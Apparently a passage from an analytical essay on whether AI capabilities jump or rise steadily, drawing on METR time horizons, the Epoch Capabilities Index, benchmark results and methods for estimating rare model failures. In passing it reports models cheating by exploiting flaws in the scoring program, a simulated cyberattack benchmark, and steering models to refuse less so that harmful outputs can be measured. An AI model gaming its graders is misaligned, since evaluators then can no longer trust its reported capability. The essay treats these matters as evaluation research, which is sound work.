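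Chance now plays a larger part in the explanation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia, a family of openly available models. Whether a Pythia model had an ability depended partly on its random seed, as in the addition experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, and when the ability appeared during training was also random. Patching a few attention heads could make abilities appear early. Much of what a model needed was therefore in place before the ability showed, which fits the hidden progress others have found within single training runs.

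If acquiring an ability is partly luck, comparing one model per size can exaggerate the effect of size or hide it. Suppose 20% of training runs at one size produce the ability, and 80% do at the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a clean jump. There is a 32% chance that both fail or both succeed, and a 4% chance that only the smaller one has the ability.

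Loss falls smoothly with model size. Under the *quantization model* of scaling, from 2024, this is because a model learns many skills abruptly but at different points, so their combined effect on loss is smooth. The same explanation applies to the smooth averages of large RL runs.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

The *p<sup>n</sup>* formula also shows how small gains per step lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If *H* is the number of steps at which the chance of finishing falls to *s*, then

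$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* at 50%, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time can complete about 7 steps, one at 99% can complete about 69, and one at 99.9% can complete about 693. The last two models would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compares real models with this formula, using a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of many common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. It only has to keep doing this without a mistake. It needs no plan or outside knowledge, because it gets the words one by one and is given the dictionary.

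The experiments covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, so most of them would have scored about the same on a one-step test. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having kept every total correct. Larger models kept their totals correct for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although this is only a rough trend because each family had at most four sizes.

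If a model's accuracy per step stayed constant and its chance of getting every step right fell to 50% by turn 15, it would get about 95.5% of its steps right. These models started near 100%, so their accuracy per step must have fallen along the way. Sinha and his co-authors confirmed this by marking a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake couldn't by itself make later turns count as wrong.

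Models might get worse over many turns because the text in front of them gets longer, or because their own earlier mistakes lead them to make more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length had some effect. But this effect shrank with size, and models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became, and increasing model size did not fix this. The researchers call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

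Versions of Qwen3 trained with RL to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting earlier turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

Reasoning made an even larger difference when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) could add no more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900.

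The jump between the two DeepSeek models doesn't come from size. On sums of 100 numbers, the version without reasoning would have failed nearly every time, but the reasoning version usually succeeded.

In real tasks, unlike in running totals, an agent can often undo a mistake or reach the goal in several ways, and the score for unbroken runs gives no credit for recovery. But Sinha and his co-authors also found self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including one in which an agent shops on a simulated website.

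Newer experiments on agents mostly support the formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs with nine models on tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step described the results better than a straight line or a threshold. The other eight had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing.

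For the 28 smooth combinations, an agent that completes 90% of 20-step tasks should complete about 81% of 40-step tasks. The paper's warning that a pass at a benchmark's usual length is almost no guide to performance twenty steps further on is therefore too strong for these combinations. The warning is right for the combinations where performance drops suddenly. It is also right in practice whenever an agent passes every test, because the evaluator then has no failures from which to estimate a rate.

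### A half-life for agents

Few real tasks come divided into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

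A simple theory predicts a ratio not far from this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life *h*:

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

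The formula *p<sup>n</sup>* applies here too, with *n* counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 51% chance of completing three equal stretches, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (the exact ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32).

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noisy data. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time rarely recovered from a failed one.

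Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant half-life much worse. On METR's older set of tasks, the model's estimated 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

The error matters more when the half-life formula is used to predict success on long tasks from success on short ones. An evaluator who knew only that the agent completed 80% of 27-minute tasks would have used the formula to predict a 9% success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's estimate for this model was 50%.

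The mismatch suggests that success falls more slowly with length than a single half-life allows. One reason could be that an agent which has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later, perhaps because it has understood the problem. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this view and gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which adds a number *k* to the formula:

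$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

A *k* of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 would need a *k* of about 0.48 to get a ratio of 0.09. Yet its fitted *k* was similar to those of other models, which puzzled Ord. He thought the most likely explanation was noise, since METR has few data for any one model.

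The same figures can also arise without any change in the failure rate. In a footnote to his first paper, Ord had pointed out that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but as tasks get longer, nearly all its successes come from the easier 60%, so its average success rate falls more and more slowly. This agent's 80% horizon is 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

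The point holds far more generally. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026), who did not take part in the experiments with random seeds, proved that if a fitted curve of the kind METR uses has a ratio of a quarter or less, tasks with constant but unequal failure rates can produce it. Tasks on which the failure rate rises can also produce it, if their difficulty varies enough. The ratio of 0.09 therefore rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but it can't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

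Running the same task twice can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, and tasks of different lengths are equally varied in difficulty. Then the share of one-hour tasks that an agent completes on both of two runs should equal the share of two-hour tasks that it completes on a single run, because completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the single-run tasks with the same success rate will be longer than two hours, and if the failure rate rises, they will be shorter.

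Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the models with the longest horizons, the matching task was typically only about 1.3 times as long in METR's older data and 1.4 times in the newer data, which suggests a rising rate. When Zhao compared runs made at different times, the evidence of a rising rate was statistically clear for all five of these models in the older data and for three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used only newer tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating the time, none of ten models showed statistically clear evidence of a rising rate.

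Even the clear results have two possible explanations. Agents may become less reliable as a task goes on, like the models in the running-total experiment when they saw their own errors. Or human working time may be a loose measure of difficulty, so that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. We can't tell from METR's data which explanation is right, because each task has only one length. Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several points.

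Repeated runs also show that an agent's success rate on a single task can be far from its average. Zhao cites an earlier count of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks often completes some of them reliably and fails others reliably. When a new model raises that average to 60%, it may always complete a particular task that the old model always failed.

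The average is also of little use for estimating very small chances. If we start from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and assume a constant failure rate, its success rate falls to one in a million on tasks that take humans about 96 hours. A Weibull curve through both of METR's figures puts that length at about 2,500 hours, and METR's own curve puts it at roughly ten million years. Ord notes that even at a 99% success rate, the Weibull curve gives a horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though both fit the data about equally well.

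## Published results of released models, 2023 to 2026

People outside the AI companies check capability at each model release, so for them a jump is a large rise in success probability from one release to the next.

Between 2023 and 2026, broad measures of ability rose fairly steadily from release to release, though faster after 2024 than before. Scores on single hard tasks were much less steady. On one test of unfamiliar games, the best score rose from 0.5% to 63% in six months. The same model scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

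A jump in level is different from a lasting change in slope. Suppose a measure of ability rises by 14 points a year. If a new model lands 7 points above the line and later models improve from there at the old rate, the level has jumped, and progress stays six months ahead of schedule. If the measure instead starts rising by 28 points a year, the slope has changed. After six months, it is also 7 points above the old line, so testers need results from later releases to distinguish the two cases. A jump in level gives testers one unusually large gap between successive models, but a doubled slope makes every later gap twice as large unless companies release models more often.

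### An index made from 41 tests

Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, stop being useful within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If enough models take both an easy test and a hard one, Epoch can tell from their scores how much harder the second test is. It can then compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard one.

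The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model *m* a capability *C<sub>m</sub>*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a steepness *α<sub>b</sub>*. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The calculation searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores together. It doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise in capability over the years isn't built into it.

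A steady rise in the index can produce sudden gains on a single benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano scored 8% with an index value of 138.8, and GPT-5 mini scored 19% with 142.0. A curve of this form through those two points climbs from 10% to 90% over about 14 index points, which is roughly a year of progress at the recent rate. If releases are three months apart, the score can rise from 37% to 63% from one model to the next. On a benchmark with a curve twice as steep, it can rise from 25% to 75%.

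On the same curve, rising from one in a million to 90% would take about 51 points, or more than three and a half years. Someone who could detect a one-in-a-million chance would see about fourteen quarterly releases during that rise, while someone who noticed nothing below 10% would see four. However, nobody has checked whether the curve is accurate at such low probabilities.

Models with similar scores on the Epoch Index can differ greatly on a single test. According to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only 2 points on the index, 161 to 159, but by more than 21 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. If a dangerous plan depends mostly on one skill, the index may barely change when that plan becomes feasible.

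The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ because the method's assumptions determine the size of a point on both scales. A rise from 115 to 130 therefore need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. We can use the index to rank models with some confidence, but whether progress is steady or sudden depends on the sizes of the gaps between them, which are much less certain.

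### Faster growth from 2024

With that caution, Epoch AI estimated that the index sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with RL to work through a problem before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

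The line looks much less straight when we compare neighbouring releases. These are the first four record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's data:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval | Rise since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 in 96 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 in 104 days |
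| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 in 16 days |

On a trend line of 14 points a year, the three rises would have been 3.7, 4.0 and 0.6 points. In December 2024, o1 might have looked like a jump, but the next model, three months later, was much closer to the line. The intervals for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two ranks higher. A single release would have to score far above the line before anyone could be sure that the difference wasn't noise.

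Epoch AI also tested which kinds of curve best predicted results held back from the fit. Three of four measures (the index itself, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line through the data since 2023. Two straight lines, one for the earlier period and one for the later, gave the best predictions across these three.

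That is good evidence for a change in slope on these tests, but weaker evidence that AI ability in general began to improve faster. *General capability* objects that the choice of benchmarks depends heavily on the models of the time. Most benchmark problems have checkable answers, and RL works best on such problems, so the tests may favour the skills that companies began to train in 2024.

Newer figures show only a modest further change. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. That is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year.

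### Time horizons outgrow the tasks

METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

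A horizon that doubles every four months grows rapidly but steadily. If a company releases a model every three months, each model's horizon should be about 1.7 times as long as the previous one's. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the horizon's growth to October 2024, six months after the acceleration in its own index.

Part of the early rise in time horizons may come from measuring them in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem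 to improve suddenly in the first range. This can't explain the continued rise after 30 minutes, where difficulty grows nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time.

METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the strongest models. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a smooth curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length falls where METR has little or no data.

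Running a model more times on each task doesn't make up for having few tasks, because many tasks give the same result every time. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose METR had only nine tasks of about 20 hours, and a model always solved or always failed each one. Solving five instead of four would put the model above 50%, so a single faulty task could determine the result.

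In November 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, including much longer ones and some with no clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

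Results from ordinary work also look less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A model with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of such tasks if they resemble METR's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they don't, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing. OpenAI's percentages don't come from a fixed set of tasks either, since staff may have given their agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved.

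### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far an AI agent can carry an attack on a simulated computer network by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and later finished it in 6 of 10.

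This looks like a jump if we count only finished attacks, but models were already completing half the steps. We can't infer much about the chance of finishing from an average of 16 steps, though. An agent that always gets stuck after step 16 has that average, and so does an agent that finishes half the time and fails at the first step otherwise.

If every step is equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt, an agent that averages 16 steps gets each step right about 95.3% of the time and finishes 21% of its attempts. To finish 30%, it needs to get each step right 96.3% of the time, so under these assumptions the two models would differ by one percentage point in reliability per step.

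Real attacks have easy and hard steps, so Opus 4.6 may well have had a much lower chance of finishing than 21%. The published averages are not enough to determine this. But AISI's step counts showed partial progress, which a pass-or-fail score would not, and anyone who saw a model complete half of the attack had reason to expect that a later one might finish.

The later improvement from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence that the true success rate rose. If the true rate were the same in both sets of attempts, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

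### The same model scores 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, places an AI agent in small game-like worlds without giving it the rules or the goal. Humans can solve all of these worlds. At launch in March 2026, the best released model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Astra was almost exactly on trend on the Epoch index, although few results from released models look more like a jump. Epoch gave it 167, and a line that starts at o3's 147.1 and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 166 in September 2026. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra's performance "a meaningful step change".

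Astra's gains on other tasks were smaller too. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The next main release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, brought more modest gains. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work.

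Astra's other ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9%, came from the same model on the same day but with a different *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and its task. As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains, ARC Prize's standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other harness kept Astra's reasoning from one move to the next.

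The new harness added 37 percentage points, compared with 62 for all the new models between March and September. But the harness had the larger effect on the odds (the ratio of success to failure), multiplying them by about 600, compared with about 330 for the new models. These scores are averages over many games, so the odds are only a rough guide to the chance of winning any one game. Still, a tester who used only the standard harness could have badly underestimated what the same model would do once it had a memory.

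A new harness, like extra thinking time, can produce a jump in capability after safety testing has ended, without further training or a new release.

This comparison is also relevant to Cohen's idea of limiting what an agent can observe. An agent that loses its notes after every move has to relearn what it had worked out, and Astra did much worse under that restriction. However, the restriction limited the agent's memory of its own thoughts, not how many signals it could receive from the game. The limit also protects people only while it stays in place, since removing it immediately raised the agent's performance.

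### Other reasons why a score can jump

Testers often change more than the model between two results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes, or 56% longer, on the larger set that METR introduced in January 2026. That increase, with no change in the model, equals more than two and a half months of progress at one doubling every four months. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

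Companies also compare models under different conditions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. Depending on how Fable would have done on those nine, its average over all 122 could fall anywhere in a 7.4-point range, which is wider than Astra's lead.

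The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, which control how long a model thinks before it answers. A difference in thinking time can inflate a score, but it can also hide progress if the newer model gets less time. In OpenAI's OSWorld comparison, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor 75, so the gap between their scores might have been wider if both had used the same amount of time.

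A model can also score points by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks its work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review before correcting the scores. Cheating matters most on the longest tasks, because if METR has only a few of them, changing one or two results from success to failure can change the horizon a lot.

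Improvements can look larger than they were when some models are missing from the results. METR's list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR doesn't promise to test every important model. Anyone who draws a line between the models it did test may see one large jump where there were two ordinary improvements. Models that companies never release leave similar gaps in the public record.

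### Was Claude Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. Some observers thought the new model was far ahead of the trend.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* based its argument on METR's time horizon. It started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and projected 87 hours for Mythos Preview, almost three doublings, or about eight and a half months of progress at the 89-day rate. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, made a much lower forecast before METR had tested the model. He compared the general capability scores of 14 reasoning models with their time horizons, found a very close fit, and predicted 16 hours. That would be less than half a doubling, which is ordinary for two months.

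METR's result was "at least 16 hours". The tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, so this result doesn't rule out either forecast, even though the two differ by a factor of more than five. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to decide between the forecasts, because a model with a 30% chance of completing each task would complete at least two about one time in five.

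AISI's evidence is stronger, but it covers only cybersecurity. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI found that recent progress on its cyber tasks was above the earlier trend, and Mythos Preview's completed network attacks fit that finding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about large language models, instead read the Epoch index as evidence that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend.

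Both can be right, since a model can improve sharply at hacking and barely move an index of 41 benchmarks. Public figures for a closely related model support Marcus's reading of the index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June as the first widely available model of the Mythos class, scored 161. The trend line from o3, rising 14 points a year, reaches about 163 that month. Epoch's values vary slightly between editions, so the small shortfall means little, but the score shows no sign of an overall jump.

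Anthropic used its own version of the index to judge Mythos Preview. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders can't check most of those benchmarks, but the benchmarks do give Anthropic more tests that its best models still fail, which may make its version more informative about the newest models.

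The most detailed evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal results, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi explains that the scores of the newer unreleased models continue along a steeper line, which doesn't fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Someone who looks only at public models can still argue for that single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October 2026, so there are several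 points after Mythos.

That favours a change in slope over a single jump, at least on Anthropic's index. The size of the change is less clear. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method of analysis. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

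Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. For now, outsiders have to judge from Anthropic's public models, whose results fit a single jump at Mythos about as well as a lasting change in the speed of progress.

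## Studies of tests meant to give early warning

When the probability of success can rise quickly, a test gives early warning only if it detects a plan while it still nearly always fails, or measures something that improves before the plan does. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly with language models. Repeated sampling can in principle detect any pass rate, but it soon requires too much compute. Splitting a plan into parts and testing each one requires far less, but it can badly underestimate the ability of an agent that finds another route to the goal.

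### What ten failures show

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on a task *N* times and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and the true pass rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on the pass rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the pass rate |
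|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

An agent with a 20% pass rate fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so an evaluator who sees ten failures can't tell it from an agent that never succeeds. At a pass rate of one in a million, the evaluator needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If each attempt takes an hour, that is over 340 years of computer time. Cohen's bait avoids these repeated attempts because the agent estimates its own chances, and a single attempt exposes it.

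Running more attempts at each check also adds less warning than one might expect. In the earlier example, a long plan's success rate rises from one in a million to 90% as its failure rate per step halves seven times, with one check after each halving. With ten attempts per check, the evaluator will probably see the first success when the rate is 18%, four checks before it reaches 90%. With 3,000 attempts per check, the first success will probably come at 0.1%, six checks before, so 300 times as many attempts add two checks of warning.

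The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Agents often solve a given task either every time or never, so thousands of attempts at one task may reveal little about a similar one. UK AISI warns that conventional analyses overlook this grouping of results by task and subject, so they can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities.

### Measuring very small pass rates

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each question until one or two were right, up to a limit of 100,000 tries. If the second right answer comes on try 5,000, the estimated pass rate is 2/5,000, or 0.04%. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had pass rates of around one in 100,000, and pass rates rose steadily with model size.

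The rise followed a formula related to *p<sup>n</sup>*. The chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, and the loss on each token falls with model size *M* in a regular way. This gives

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-cM^{-\alpha}}$$

where *c* and *α* depend on the task. If *α* is 1, each doubling of model size replaces the pass rate with its square root, just as halving the failure rate per step does. Hu and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, with some help from the models' loss on the hardest questions, and predicted the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter model:

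| Test | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), models trained on code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The headline result is in the top row, where the prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual score. That accuracy must have been partly luck, because one or two successes per question give only a rough estimate. The prediction for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much training compute.

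Stopping at the first right answer also inflates the average estimate. When the true pass rate is 0.1%, the estimates average about 0.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. For a safety test, overestimating the pass rate is less dangerous than underestimating it.

Some abilities improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. Progress accelerated with model size on five of them. On the other three, the smallest models produced no correct answers in 100,000 tries, so there were too few data points to judge.

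Compounding across steps can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the formula, the whole task either follows it too or improves more slowly than the formula predicts. They suggested that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results well, but they called their test of this explanation superficial. If the explanation is right, an evaluator could measure a tiny pass rate accurately and still get the forecast wrong, because the measurements would reflect only the weaker mechanism.

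More recent methods estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used *importance sampling*, which draws samples from an altered model that produces the rare event more often and then corrects for the difference. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. They created the altered model by adding a fixed vector to the original's internal calculations, which made the altered model less likely to refuse.

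Their results show that ordinary testing misses most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%. Importance sampling matched such brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

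Testing a more compliant version of a model works well when the original has a skill but usually refuses to use it. It is less promising when the original barely has the skill, because making a model more compliant is unlikely to make it more able. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become extremely noisy or collapse if the altered model seldom produces the original's most likely failures.

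*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use the altered model. The method pauses the model partway through writing many answers, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, and copies the promising ones while dropping some of the others. If an unfinished answer represents 1% of the total probability, ten copies of it represent 0.1% each. The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it noisier. To group answers well, evaluators need some sign that an answer is heading toward the rare event, and they may not have one for a plan that no model has ever completed.

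For still rarer events, a method can fail without any visible sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, reports that searches for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often find none. The estimate is then zero, which an evaluator could wrongly find reassuring.

### From a small test to a large deployment

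A developer may test a model on a thousand requests, while users send it billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures testers almost never see will then occur regularly. Outsiders may mistake this for a sudden change in the model, when only the number of requests has increased.

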